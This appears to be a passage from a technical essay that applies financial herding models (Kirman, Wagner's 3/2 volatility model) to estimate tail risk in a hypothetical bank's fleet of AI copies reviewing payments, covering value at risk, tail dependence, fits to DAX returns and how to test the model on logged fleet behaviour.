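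Later evidence supports a square-root law for orders. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) reports that price changes grow with the square root of order size, whereas most academic papers had assumed the linear response that ordinary supply and demand curves imply. In Bitcoin trading, the law held even for price changes 30 times smaller than the transaction fees. These results are about the size of orders, but Wagner needs a law about the mix of traders. Applying them to traders assumes that demand is proportional to the number of traders.

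He therefore adds an argument borrowed from the physics of magnets. Suppose all traders settle on a common size of return v that minimizes a collective cost:

cost = (β/4)·nF·v⁴ − (α/2)·nS·v².

α and β are positive constants. The v⁴ term represents the fundamentalists' dislike of risk, and the v² term represents the noise traders' willingness to accept large moves. Setting the derivative to zero gives β·nF·v³ = α·nS·v, so v = √((α/β) × nS/nF), which is the square-root law.

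The square root depends on the powers in the cost. If the fundamentalists' cost grew as v³ instead of v⁴, the same calculation would give the linear law. Wagner defends the fourth power as the standard form for systems near a critical point, where small influences have large effects. He also cites Plerou and colleagues, who found that the size of returns over short intervals grew as the order imbalance to the power 1/2.9, close to the 1/3 that the theory predicts. He gets a square root in two variants of the model as well, but both behave like the original for small returns, so they add little independent support.

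Another prediction is that the typical return grows as the square root of the time over which it is measured. The observed exponent of 0.51 is close to the predicted 0.5, but an ordinary random walk predicts the same value. Wagner concedes that the choice between the laws has to rest on data, and his fit to the DAX favors the square root. A fleet of AI copies has no order book, so its loss rule has to be measured from its own errors.

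### The 3/2 model in finance

The 3/2 model is older than its link to herding. According to Zheng and Zeng, Heston studied it in 1997 and Alan Lewis in 2000 because its formulas are tractable, and Dong-Hyun Ahn and Bin Gao used it for short-term interest rates in 1999. The model is tractable because inverting the variance, the step Wagner took in reverse, gives a square-root process, whose probabilities have known formulas.

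Others have arrived at the 3/2 model without assuming that traders copy one another. *Exact Pricing and Hedging Formulas of Long Dated Variance Swaps* (2010) connects it to Eckhard Platen's minimal market model, which describes a diversified share index whose volatility rises when the index falls. The noise in that index's squared volatility is proportional to the squared volatility raised to the power 3/2. In 2007, Peter Carr and Jian Sun derived the 3/2 form from two assumptions about variance swaps, which are contracts that pay according to how much a price fluctuates. A good fit of the 3/2 model to prices is therefore not evidence of herding.

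The 3/2 model was not widely used until trading in volatility itself became popular. The VIX is an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next month, and traders can buy options on it. They pay relatively more for options that pay out only when the VIX becomes very high, a pattern known as an upward-sloping smile. *Joint Pricing in SPX and VIX Derivative Markets* (2024) recounts that the 3/2 model reproduces this pattern, while the Heston model produces the wrong slope.

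The reason is that when the variance quadruples, its percentage noise halves in the Heston model and doubles in the 3/2 model. A high VIX is therefore more stable than a low one under Heston and less stable under 3/2. But in the 3/2 model the level of the VIX completely determines its volatility, which *Joint Pricing in SPX and VIX Derivative Markets* describes as too restrictive for pricing S&P 500 and VIX options together.

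### Evidence for and against the power 3/2

Researchers have also estimated directly how the noise in the variance grows. If it grows as the variance to some power, that power is 0.5 in the Heston model and 1.5 in the 3/2 model. Zheng and Zeng collect estimates from US share indices:

| Study | Data | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|
| Ishida and Engle (2002) | 30 years of daily S&P 500 returns | 1.71 |
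| Jones (2003) | 14 years of S&P 100 returns and option prices | 1.33 |
| Chacko and Viceira (2003) | 35 years of weekly returns | 1.10 |
| Chacko and Viceira (2003) | 71 years of monthly returns | 1.65 |
| Bakshi and colleagues (2006) | Volatility implied by S&P 100 options | 1.27 |

All five estimates are far above 0.5, but three of them are closer to 1.25, the power the linear law implies, than to the 3/2 model's 1.5. These studies therefore can't show which of the two loss rules is right.

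Later work points to a lower power. In *How does the volatility of volatility depend on volatility?*, Rømer and Poulsen (2020) found a power close to 1, as in a log-normal model, using 20 years of S&P 500 variance measured from intraday price moves. Neither herding law gives that value. According to Itkin (2026), in *DSINC beyond Heston*, studies that combine returns, measured variance and option prices favor noise that grows faster than the square root of the variance. This is stronger evidence against the Heston model than for the 3/2 model.

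*Appraising Model Complexity in Option Pricing* (Cummins and Esposito, 2025) compared 28 models on S&P 500 options. The typical pricing error, as a share of the option's strike price, was larger with 3/2 noise (0.516%) than with the Heston model (0.474%) or a log-normal model (0.407%). But the paper's 3/2 version kept Heston's linear drift, so it lacked the faster recovery from high variance in Wagner's equation. The result is therefore evidence against 3/2 noise combined with linear drift, and only indirect evidence against the herding version.

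The 4/2 model combines the Heston and 3/2 models by making volatility a weighted sum of √u and 1/√u. In herding terms, the market becomes volatile both when very few agents check and when very many do. Zhu and Wang (2019), in *Unified Approach for the Affine and Non-affine Models*, found that the 4/2 model fitted S&P 500 data better than either the Heston or the 3/2 model. Some improvement in fit was expected because it contains both as special cases.

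Having only one random factor may be a bigger problem than the power of the noise. Rømer and Poulsen found that volatility models with one random factor can't reproduce the correlation between volatility and its own values more than a few weeks earlier. In *Volatility models in practice*, Abi Jaber and Li (2024) compared newer models on S&P 500 options that expire in one week to three years. Among the best were a model with two random factors and one in which volatility depends on the past path of prices. Wagner's herding process has one random factor and one relaxation time, so it would probably also fail to reproduce long-lasting correlations in a fleet whose copies respond to influences on several time scales.

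## Calculating tail risk from the 3/2 model

The 3/2 equation describes how the variance moves from day to day. To find out how often a fleet makes an extreme error, an analyst also needs to know how much time the variance spends at each level. The herding rates determine this if the variance is proportional to 1/u, as it is under the square-root law, but that law is still an assumption for a fleet.

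In the running example, the fluctuation r is the fleet's net error on one day minus its long-run average. The net error is the value of payments the fleet wrongly approved minus the value of payments it wrongly blocked. The standard deviation of r, σ, is $100,000, which is an invented figure. As in the market model, r = r0 × η/√u, where r0 is a constant and η is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one.

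### The distribution of the variance

In the long run, the share of checkers x has a density proportional to x^(a2/b − 1) × (1 − x)^(a1/b − 1). Substituting x = (b/a1)u turns the second factor into e^(−u) when a1/b is large. The result is a gamma distribution:

w(u) = u^(a2/b − 1) × e^(−u) / Γ(a2/b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The variance V = r0²/u is one over a gamma variable, up to a constant, so it has an inverse-gamma distribution. Its average is

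E[V] = r0²/(a2/b − 1),

which is finite only if a2/b is above 1.

With a2/b = 2, the average variance is r0², so σ equals r0. The variance is below 60% of its average on half of all days, but it is more than four times the average on 2.6% of days and more than ten times on 0.5%.

Herding also raises the average variance. If the variance is g/x for some constant g, its average is g × a1/(a2 − b), compared with about g × a1/a2 without copying. In the running example, copying doubles the average variance, although the average share of checkers stays at 5%. This happens because days with very few checkers raise the variance more than days with many checkers lower it.

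### The tail index

On a day with a known u, the fluctuation follows a bell curve with variance r0²/u. Averaging these bell curves over the gamma distribution gives the long-run density of r:

f(r) ∝ ∫ √u × e^(−r²u/(2r0²)) × u^(a2/b − 1) × e^(−u) du ∝ (1 + r²/(2r0²))^(−a2/b − 1/2).

This is a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, and its number of degrees of freedom is 2a2/b. For large r the density falls as r to the power −(2a2/b + 1), so the chance of exceeding r falls as r to the power −2a2/b. The tail index is therefore

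n = 2 × a2/b.

Wagner writes the same result as 2β + 2, with β = a2/b − 1.

We can also derive the exponent with a rougher argument. An ordinary draw of η produces a fluctuation of size r only if u is as small as about (r0/r)². Under the gamma density, the probability that u is below a small number ε is proportional to ε^(a2/b). Substituting (r0/r)² for ε gives a probability proportional to r^(−2a2/b).

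The tail gets thinner as the rate at which copies return to checking on their own rises relative to the recruitment rate. The rate a1 at which copies start following on their own affects the size of a typical fluctuation but not the tail index. A different loss rule would change the index. Under the linear law, it is a2/b, which is only 2 in the running example.

| a2/b | Tail index | Finite moments | Chance of a fluctuation beyond 5σ, in either direction |
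|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | Below order 3 | 0.32% |
| 2 (running example) | 4 | Below order 4 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 6 | Below order 6 | 0.087% |
| 5 | 10 | Below order 10 | 0.023% |
| Constant variance (normal distribution) | None | All | 0.00006% |

In each row, σ is the standard deviation of that row's distribution. The moment of order q, which is the average of |r| to the power q, is finite only if q is below 2a2/b. The average size of a fluctuation is therefore finite if a2/b is above 0.5, the variance if it is above 1, skewness if it is above 1.5 and kurtosis if it is above 2.

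Kurtosis is infinite in the running example, which lies exactly on the boundary between finite and infinite kurtosis. Any sample would still give a finite estimate, but that estimate would tend to keep rising as the record got longer. The estimate of σ would also converge more slowly than textbook error bars suggest, because those error bars assume a finite fourth moment.

### Fluctuations beyond five standard deviations

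With a tail index of 4, the chance of a large fluctuation has a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator:

P(|r| > mσ) = ½(1 − c)²(2 + c), with c = m/√(m² + 2).

For m = 5, c is 0.9623 and the chance is 0.21%, or about once in 470 days. A normal distribution with the same σ gives 0.00006%, or about once in 4,800 years.

A team would not see this difference in small fluctuations. Beyond one standard deviation, the t distribution gives a lower probability than the normal distribution, 23% against 32%. Beyond two, the probabilities are almost equal, 4.7% against 4.6%, so a team that tested its error model at the usual 95% level would find nothing wrong. Beyond three, the t distribution gives 1.3% and the normal distribution 0.27%. For large m the formula is close to 1.5/m⁴, so doubling the threshold divides the probability by nearly 16.

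Most extreme fluctuations come from ordinary draws on days with few checkers. When 50 copies check, the day's standard deviation is 0.73σ, and a 5σ fluctuation would be almost seven times that. When five check, the day's standard deviation is 2.3σ, and the chance of exceeding 5σ is about 3%. On days when the fluctuation is exactly 5σ, the average number of checkers is about five.

This affects the formula's accuracy because u is continuous but copies come in whole numbers. An exact count for 1,000 copies, treating a fleet with no checkers as if it had one, gives a 0.28% chance of exceeding five standard deviations instead of the formula's 0.21%. In the same count, the day's standard deviation can't exceed about 4.9 times the long-run figure, which it reaches with a single checker. The power law therefore fails far enough into the tail, and at 20 standard deviations it overstates the chance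 by a factor of more than fifty. A larger fleet with the same a1/b and a2/b would follow the power law further into the tail.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks usually express tail risk with two numbers. The 99% value at risk is the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded on a given day. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 1% of days. Both measure losses in only one direction, which here means net wrongful approvals.

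Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, derive a formula for the expected shortfall of a t distribution. For a distribution centred on zero it is

ES = s × (n + T²)/((n − 1)(1 − α)) × τ(T),

where α is the confidence level, n is the number of degrees of freedom, T is the value that a standard t variable stays below with probability α, and τ is the standard t density. The value at risk is s × T.

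The scale s is smaller than the standard deviation σ, because a standard t variable with four degrees of freedom has a variance of 2. An analyst who starts from a measured σ must therefore multiply it by √((n − 2)/n), which is 0.707 in the running example, to get s. *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations* (2011) includes this correction in its formulas. Leaving it out would overstate every risk figure by 41%.

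At 99.9%, T is 7.173 and τ(T) is 0.000524. The fraction in the formula is then 55.45/0.003, or about 18,500, and the expected shortfall is 0.707 × 18,500 × 0.000524 ≈ 6.85 standard deviations.

| | Normal distribution | 3/2 model, a2/b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99% | 2.33σ ($233,000) | 2.65σ ($265,000) |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 2.67σ ($267,000) | 3.69σ ($369,000) |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 3.09σ ($309,000) | 5.07σ ($507,000) |
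| Expected shortfall, 99.9% | 3.37σ ($337,000) | 6.85σ ($685,000) |

The two 99% values at risk differ by only 14%, but the 99.9% expected shortfall doubles. A bank that monitored only its 99% value at risk could badly underestimate its losses on the worst days.

Expected shortfall also stays well above value at risk, even at extreme thresholds. Norton and colleagues show that the ratio of the two is n/(n − 1) for a pure power law with index n, or 4/3 when the index is 4. For a normal distribution, the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so a loss that exceeds an extreme threshold usually does so only slightly.

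They also recommend the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the share of worst outcomes whose losses average a given amount. In the running example, 0.11% of days bring a loss above 5σ, but the worst 0.33% of days lose 5σ on average. If the bank holds a reserve of $500,000, the second figure is more cautious because it accounts for how far losses exceed the reserve.

### The day after a large fluctuation

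The figures so far apply to a day picked at random. Today's fluctuation changes the forecast for tomorrow because it is evidence about how many copies are checking.

Let v be the absolute size of today's fluctuation. Observing v multiplies the density of u by √u × e^(−v²u/(2r0²)), the likelihood of such a fluctuation for each u. The product is again a gamma density, concentrated on smaller values of u if v was large. If u barely moves overnight, averaging tomorrow's bell curves over this updated density gives another Student t distribution. Its tail index is 2a2/b + 1, and its scale is

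√(2β × E[v²] + v²), with β = a2/b − 1.

Tomorrow's fluctuation divided by this scale has the same distribution whatever happened today. Wagner tested this scaling law on share prices.

In the running example β is 1 and E[v²] is σ². After a perfectly quiet day (v = 0) the scale is √2σ, or 1.41σ. After a five-sigma day it is √27σ, or 5.20σ. To turn these scales into standard deviations, an analyst divides them by √(2β + 1), which is √3 here. Tomorrow's variance is then

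(2σ² + v²)/3,

a weighted average in which the long-run variance counts for two thirds and today's squared fluctuation for one third. The standard deviation for tomorrow is 0.82σ after a quiet day and 3σ after a five-sigma day.

A very large error is much stronger evidence of how many copies are checking than a quiet day is, because small errors are common even when few copies check. The chance that the next day's fluctuation exceeds 5σ is 0.05% after a perfectly quiet day and 8.4% after a 5σ day, about 160 times as high.

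The assumption that u barely moves is weakest after an extreme day, when the variance changes fastest. It still works well here, since the exact solution of the square-root process gives a next-day standard deviation of 2.96σ, compared with 3σ under the assumption.

The same solution gives the expected standard deviation after a five-sigma day, which is 2.4σ ten days later, 1.8σ after 30 days, 1.2σ after 100 days and 1.1σ after 200 days. The variance falls fastest at first, losing 43% of its excess over the long-run average in ten days. The decline later becomes exponential, with the relaxation time of 105 days. If it had been exponential at that rate from the start, the variance would have lost only 9% of its excess in ten days.

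The correlation between the sizes of two fluctuations behaves the same way. It is 0.26 for consecutive days, 0.14 for days a month apart and 0.06 for days 100 days apart, and it approaches ⅛ × e^(−t/105) for long gaps of t days. So the model has a single memory time, though short records can make the memory look more complicated. An analyst should calculate these correlations from absolute fluctuations rather than their squares, because the squares have a finite variance only if a2/b is above 2, and otherwise their correlation is undefined.

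### Two tasks with one shared variance

Suppose the same 1,000 copies also review refund requests, and a copy that follows the log does so in both tasks. The directions of the two errors are unrelated: a day of wrongly approved payments is as likely to bring wrongly blocked refunds as wrongly approved ones. The two fluctuations are

r1 = r0 × η1/√u and r2 = r0 × η2/√u,

with independent draws η1 and η2 but the same u. Their correlation is exactly zero, yet they are not independent, because a day with few checkers makes both of them large.

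The usual measure of how likely two variables are to be extreme together is the coefficient of tail dependence. Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, defines it as the probability that one variable is beyond an extreme quantile, given that the other is beyond the same quantile of its own distribution, in the limit as the quantile becomes more extreme. The limit is zero if the variables are independent.

It can be worked out directly here. The first error exceeds a large level r only if η1 is positive and u is below (r0 × η1/r)². For both errors to exceed r, both draws must be positive and u must be below the same expression with the smaller draw in place of η1. Since the chance of u falling below ε is proportional to ε^(a2/b), the coefficient is

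λ = E[min(η1, η2)^n] / E[η1^n],

where n is the tail index and each average counts a case as zero if a draw in it is negative. For n = 4 this comes to 1/2 − 4/(3π), or 0.076.

The general formula for a t distribution, which Ruppert and *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) both give, also allows for a correlation ρ between the two variables:

λ = 2 × F(−√((n + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where F is the cumulative distribution of a standard t variable with n + 1 degrees of freedom. At zero correlation, λ is 0.12 for a tail index of 3, 0.08 for 4 and 0.03 for 6.

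A coefficient of 0.08 is large compared with the chance of an extreme error on a random day. When the payment error in the running example exceeds 5σ in either direction, the refund error has a 16% chance of doing so too, compared with 0.21% on a random day. As the threshold rises, this probability approaches 15%, which is twice λ because the second error can go in either direction. Both errors exceed 5σ on about one day in 2,900, compared with one in 220,000 for two independent tasks with the same fat tails.

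Risk models often join variables with a normal copula, which gives them the dependence pattern of a joint normal distribution, whatever their individual distributions are. Its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. At zero correlation the variables are independent, so a normal copula fitted to the two tasks would allow joint extremes only by coincidence.

*Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) gives a coefficient for how fast joint extremes become rarer under a normal copula. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient implies that the chance of a second extreme given the first falls toward zero, roughly as the cube root of the chance of the first. The table below compares a normal-copula pair at this correlation with the two uncorrelated tasks.

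| Chance that the second error is extreme, given that the first is, in the same direction | Normal copula, correlation 0.5 | Shared variance, correlation 0, index 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% of days | 13% | 9.5% |
| Worst 0.1% of days | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Limit | 0 | 7.6% |

On the worst day in a thousand, the uncorrelated tasks are more likely to fail together than the correlated ones.

Looking at correlations only on bad days wouldn't reveal the danger either. Malevergne and Sornette show in *Investigating Extreme Dependences* that if two variables have a joint t distribution with zero correlation, their correlation is still zero on the days when one of them is extreme. If the overall correlation isn't zero, selecting those days changes it even though the underlying relationship is the same. A better check for a shared variance is to correlate the absolute sizes of the errors.

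Spreading the fleet's work over more tasks gives less protection than it appears to. If 100 tasks have independent draws but share the same u, their average error has one tenth the standard deviation of a single task's error, but it follows the same t distribution after rescaling. The chance that it exceeds five of its own standard deviations is therefore still 0.21%. If each task had its own independent variance, the average would be much closer to a normal distribution.

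### Comparison with the square-root model

These predictions depend on the variance being high when few copies check. If the variance is instead proportional to u, as in the Heston-type square-root model, the same herding rates produce a much thinner tail. With a2/b = 2, the chance of exceeding mσ is (1 + m) × e^(−2m), which falls exponentially, so all moments are finite. The two models give almost the same 99% value at risk, so distinguishing them requires data on either rarer events or what happens after a large error.

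| | Independent copies | Square-root model | 3/2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the tail | Normal | Exponential | Power law, index 4 |
| Chance of exceeding 5σ | 0.00006% | 0.027% | 0.21% |
| Value at risk, 99% | 2.33σ | 2.60σ | 2.65σ |
| Expected shortfall, 99.9% | 3.37σ | 4.45σ | 6.85σ |
| Standard deviation on the day after a five-sigma day | σ | 1.7σ | 3.0σ |
| Tail dependence of two uncorrelated tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

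## Fitting the model to data and testing it

Wagner tested his version of the 3/2 model on daily returns of the DAX from January 1973 to February 2002, about 7,300 trading days. He fitted three numbers: the typical size of a return, the rate at which the variance reverts to its average, and β, which equals a2/b − 1 and sets the tail.

### The fit to the DAX

Wagner estimated β in three ways. He first fitted the long-run distribution to all the returns, ignoring their order, and got 1.115 ± 0.068, which implies a tail index of 4.2. He then took pairs of returns 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 days apart and found the parameters that made them most likely. This gave a β of 1.083 ± 0.020 and a relaxation rate of 0.0075 per day, so the variance has a decay time of about 133 trading days, or half a year.

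The third estimate used the scaling law for consecutive days. Wagner divided each return by the scale that the previous day's return implies, and sorted the results into four groups by the size of the previous day's return. With the right β, all four groups should have the same distribution. The distributions matched for β near 1.1 but not for 0.4, 0.7 or 3, and the best fit was 1.1 ± 0.2.

Wagner calls this agreement very remarkable, but the three estimates come from the same returns, so their agreement is more a sign that the model is consistent than confirmation of its value of β. The error of 0.020 is probably too small, because each day appears in up to ten of the pairs and adding up the pairs' likelihoods treats them as separate evidence.

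The square-root law did better than the linear law. A test of the long-run distribution gave a probability of 60% for the square-root law and about 1% for the linear law, mostly because of small returns. The linear law also needed a decay time of 37 days to match the correlations at short lags, and then failed at long ones. But the two laws made similar forecasts of extreme days:

| Absolute return above | Days predicted, square-root law | Days predicted, linear law | Days observed |
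|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 13.8 | 13.0 | 24 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 9 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |

The herding model predicted 13.8 days beyond five standard deviations, and there were 24. A normal distribution would have done far worse, predicting 0.004. With 13.8 expected, the chance of 24 or more would be only 0.8% if extreme days were independent. In the model, however, they cluster, which with Wagner's parameters raises the standard deviation of the count from 3.7 to about 9. The excess is then only slightly more than one standard deviation, which is weak evidence against the model. Even a correct model can be off by a factor of two over 29 years.

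The extreme days in the table give little information about the tail index. The square-root law implies an index of about 4 and the linear law about 6, yet their forecasts differ by less than one day at every threshold. An analyst who fits a fleet's errors without knowing the loss rule could get either index.

### Slow clustering leaves few independent episodes

Wagner also split the data into five periods of about six years and estimated β in each.

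| Period | β | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|
| January 1973 to October 1978 | 4.3 ± 1.4 | 10.6 |
| November 1978 to August 1984 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 8.6 |
| September 1984 to July 1990 | 0.98 ± 0.12 | 4.0 |
| August 1990 to March 1996 | 1.04 ± 0.15 | 4.1 |
| April 1996 to February 2002 | 1.86 ± 0.35 | 5.7 |
| Whole record | 1.115 ± 0.068 | 4.2 |

He writes that these values agree with the full record within two standard errors, but three of the five differ by slightly more than that. An analyst who used only the second period would have estimated the chance of a five-sigma day at about a fifth of what the full record implies, and the next period included the crash of October 1987.

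The estimates are erratic because volatility clusters are long and unevenly spread. A six-year period has about 1,460 trading days, but the days within a cluster all reflect the same shortage of fundamentalists. When estimating an average, a record of T days with relaxation time τ is equivalent to about T/(2τ) independent observations. By this measure, the whole DAX record contains about 27 independent observations, and each six-year period contains five or six.

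A fleet with a relaxation time of 100 days produces fewer than two such episodes a year. To match the full DAX record, the bank would have to watch its 1,000 copies for 15 years. Three years would match only one of Wagner's six-year periods, which gave values of β from 0.98 to 4.3. Even measuring the average share of checkers to within half a percentage point would take about 26 years.

No bank will run the same model for that long, so the bank needs to find more episodes elsewhere. Ten separate test fleets, each with its own log, would produce as many episodes in 18 months as one fleet does in 15 years. If copies switch after a certain number of payments rather than a certain number of days, a test fleet could also process payments faster than the real one.

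### Different crowds can fit the same returns

In an earlier paper, Wagner, in *Volatility Cluster and Herding*, tried a simpler use of Kirman's model on the DAX. The number of fundamentalists was fixed, and the noise traders switched only between optimism and pessimism. This version had several faults:

- Very small price moves were far too common.
- The correlation between the sizes of moves dropped too little at first and then faded too fast.
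- All clusters had moves of about the same size, while real clusters come in all sizes.
- The price could not leave a fixed band around its fundamental value, so fundamentalists had a strategy that always won.

Wagner concluded that the timing of clusters ruled out a model with only two groups. Letting noise traders become fundamentalists, and vice versa, fixed most of these problems. His 3/2 version keeps this kind of switching but replaces the herding between optimists and pessimists with random noise.

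Noise traders made up about 30% of traders on average in the repaired model and nearly all of them in the 3/2 version. Both models fit the DAX reasonably well, so a good fit is weak evidence about the mix of traders.

Alfarano and colleagues fitted the linear law to DAX returns from 1959 to 1998 by maximum likelihood, under two assumptions about the noise traders' changes of mood. With changes of a fixed size and random sign, the estimated tail index was 14 and the average share of noise traders was 9%. With changes spread evenly over a range, the estimates were 4.9 and 77%. The second version fitted better, but nobody can observe the mood directly to check either assumption.

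The clock is another assumption. In Kirman's model, the rate at which one agent recruits another is constant, but real markets trade more when they are volatile. Kononovicius and Gontis let the rate of events rise as y^α, where y is the ratio of noise traders to fundamentalists. They exempted only the fundamentalists' spontaneous switches. Under the linear law, the tail index becomes

a2/b + α

instead of a2/b. The tail is thinner because the market hurries through its turbulent states. With a2/b = 2, as in the running example, raising α from 0 to 2 raises the index from 2 to 4. Combining their clock with Wagner's square-root law would give 2(a2/b + α).

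The variable clock also changes how long the market seems to remember. The strength of slow fluctuations, measured by the power spectrum, grows towards low frequencies as 1/f^s, with

s = 1 + (a2/b + α − 2)/(1 + α).

The process then has no visible relaxation time over a wide range of frequencies, as if it had a very long memory, although its next state depends only on the present one. A fleet could behave like this if copies consulted the log more often when things went wrong. An analyst can check whether they do by comparing consultations per hour in calm and turbulent periods.

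*Consentaneous agent-based and stochastic model of the financial markets* (Gontis and Kononovicius, 2014) combines this clock with three groups of traders and outside noise. One set of parameters reproduced the returns of selected stocks in New York, Warsaw and Vilnius, even though trading in Vilnius was up to 50 times less intense. But the outside noise already had a fat tail, and Gaussian noise fitted much worse, so herding doesn't explain the whole tail of the returns.

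The same two researchers proposed a test for apparent memory in *Spurious memory in non-equilibrium stochastic models of imitative behavior* (2017). A burst is a spell in which the volatility stays above some threshold. If the volatility follows a single random process without memory, the number of bursts falls as their duration to the power 3/2, up to a cutoff. A process with true long memory generally gives a different exponent. (The 3/2 here is a general property of random motion and has nothing to do with the name of the 3/2 model.)

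*The consentaneous model of the financial markets exhibiting spurious nature of long-range memory* (2017) applied the test to the dollar prices of the euro, gold and silver and found broad agreement with 3/2. In its simulations, however, adding outside noise to a memoryless process destroyed the 3/2 law, and adding the daily trading pattern restored it, so the test is hard to interpret without knowing which noises are present. The simulations also used 1.1 for the ratio that corresponds to a2/b, while the 2014 paper had used 0.1. Market data alone therefore seem to determine this ratio poorly, even though it sets the tail.

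### Fat tails and clusters without herding

The main objection to reading these fits as evidence of herding is that many other mechanisms also produce fat tails and clusters. GARCH models, the standard example, contain no agents. They set tomorrow's variance to a constant plus fixed fractions of today's variance and today's squared return.

Wagner's scaling test can't rule out GARCH models. His model makes tomorrow's variance a constant plus a fraction of today's squared return, which is the same form as ARCH(1), the simplest model in the GARCH family. An ARCH(1) model with suitable fat-tailed shocks would pass the test on consecutive days just as well. It would fail at longer lags because its memory fades within days, but GARCH models with longer memory might not. Kazakevicius and colleagues found that a GARCH model with nonlinear feedback can reproduce the same 1/f spectrum as their herding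 models.

Self-exciting models, such as Hawkes processes, are a second alternative. In the quadratic version, past price trends raise future volatility. *Exact asymptotic solutions to nonlinear Hawkes processes* (2021) derives a power law for a process of this type even when the feedback has only a short memory. A fleet could have such feedback if customers resubmitted wrongly blocked payments, which would increase the number of difficult cases.

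This rival also explains why past price trends affect later volatility, which Kirman's model does not. *Multivariate Quadratic Hawkes Processes* (2022) lists this asymmetry in time among the main regularities of real prices. Wagner's model produces returns that look statistically the same forwards and backwards, because every change in the mix of traders is as frequent as its reverse. If a run of errors in one direction tends to come before turbulence in a fleet, but not after it, something other than Kirman's herding must be involved.

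Other agent models produce similar results from quite different behaviour. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) models funds that buy underpriced assets with borrowed money. When prices fall, lenders' limits force the funds to sell, which pushes prices down further. According to *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011), the fat tails disappear if the funds can't borrow. In *Bubbles, crashes and intermittency in agent based market models*, volatility clusters even though each agent acts independently.

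Fat tails and clusters can have different causes. *A queueing theory description of fat-tailed price returns in imperfect financial markets* (2009) describes a market in which herding by slow traders produces the fat tails, while fast traders who misread new information produce the clusters. If the fast traders read the information correctly, the clusters disappear but the fat tails remain.

Even evidence for herding wouldn't show that Kirman's rule is the right one. Franke and Westerhoff (2014), in *Why a simple herding model may generate the stylized facts*, got a good fit to the S&P 500 with a rule in which the chance of switching depends exponentially on the majority. They treated the population as infinite, so the random recruitment that drives Kirman's model plays no part. Volatility in their model changes because chartists' orders are noisier than fundamentalists'.

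The best reply to these objections is to measure switching directly. Researchers usually have to infer traders' states from prices, but *Estimation of an agent-based model of investor sentiment formation in financial markets* (Lux, 2012) uses weekly opinion surveys to estimate how strongly German investors influence one another. A bank can observe its own fleet more directly, because it can record what every copy reads. If measured switching rates correctly predict the size and timing of errors with no free parameters, GARCH and the other rival models offer no comparable explanation.

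### Testing the model on a fleet

For each payment, the bank should log the time, the copy, the versions of the model and prompt, the verdict, and later the correct verdict. The bank can't tell from the verdict alone whether a copy was checking or following, so it also needs to record which log entries the copy read and whether it opened the evidence.

With nC copies checking and nF following at each moment, the logarithm of the likelihood of the record is, up to a constant,

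ln L = Σ ln(a1 + b·nF) + Σ ln(a2 + b·nC) − ∫ [nC(a1 + b·nF) + nF(a2 + b·nC)] dt.

The first sum runs over all switches to following, the second over all switches to checking, and the integral over the whole period. The best estimates of a1, a2 and b are the values that maximize ln L.

With the invented rates, the 1,000 copies switch about 24 times a day, and three weeks of records would be enough to estimate b to within about 10%. The rate a2 is much harder to estimate because only 4% of switches to checking are spontaneous, and the log doesn't show which ones. After a full year, the standard error of a2 would still be about 40%, as would that of the tail index, 2a2/b. Reducing either to 10% would take about 18 years of records.

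An experiment would measure a2 much faster. Each following copy is shown a scripted log in which no other copy is checking, so if it starts to check, the switch must be spontaneous. A hundred such switches would give a2 to within 10%. At a rate of 0.0005 switches per copy per day, this takes 200,000 copy-days, for example 10,000 test copies for 20 days. One difficulty with running such experiments on real language models is making the scripted log resemble a real one.

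If the bank knows only the daily errors, it can fit the Student t distribution from the 3/2 model to them, treating the days as independent. Alfarano and colleagues point out that the estimates still converge on the right values as the record grows, but clustering makes the usual error bars too narrow. *Estimation of agent-based models using sequential Monte Carlo methods* uses a more complete method, a particle filter, which simulates many possible histories of the hidden states and gives more weight to those that match the data. The estimates can still be misleading if different combinations of parameters fit almost equally well. Ghonghadze and Lux found that strong correlations between parameter estimates bias the fit of a related herding model, and that choosing the statistics carefully reduces the bias.

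The bank can get reliable error bars by simulating the fitted model many times, each for the length of the real record, refitting it to every simulated record, and measuring the spread of the results. Franke and Westerhoff also use these simulations to test the model, rejecting it if the real data fit worse than 95% of the simulated records do.

Hill's estimator gives the tail index without assuming a particular model. It takes the k largest absolute errors, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest error, and inverts the result:

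n = k / Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1)), summed over i from 1 to k.

The Hill estimator's standard error is about n/√k for independent data, where n is the estimated tail exponent and k is the number of largest observations used. It is larger for clustered data. Alfarano and colleagues used the largest 2.5% of returns. For a fleet with a year of daily records, the same fraction is only about nine days, which gives a standard error of at least 33% of the estimate.

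The estimator is also biased if the power law starts further out in the tail than the cutoff. The t distribution in the running example has a true index of 4, but a cutoff of 2.5% gives an average estimate of about 3.4. This bias may explain much of the gap between Wagner's index of 4.2 for the DAX and the Hill estimate of 3.1 that Alfarano and colleagues report for a somewhat different period. The bank should therefore compare its Hill estimate with estimates from simulated records of the same length, using the same cutoff.

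Clustering is much easier to detect than the tail index is to estimate. The bank computes the correlation between the sizes of errors on consecutive days, then recomputes it for a thousand random shuffles of the days. Shuffling keeps every large error but destroys the order. In the running example, the true correlation is 0.26, and correlations from shuffled one-year records would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a year of data would normally be enough. If errors are always higher on Mondays, the bank should shuffle Mondays only with other Mondays, or the weekly pattern will look like clustering.

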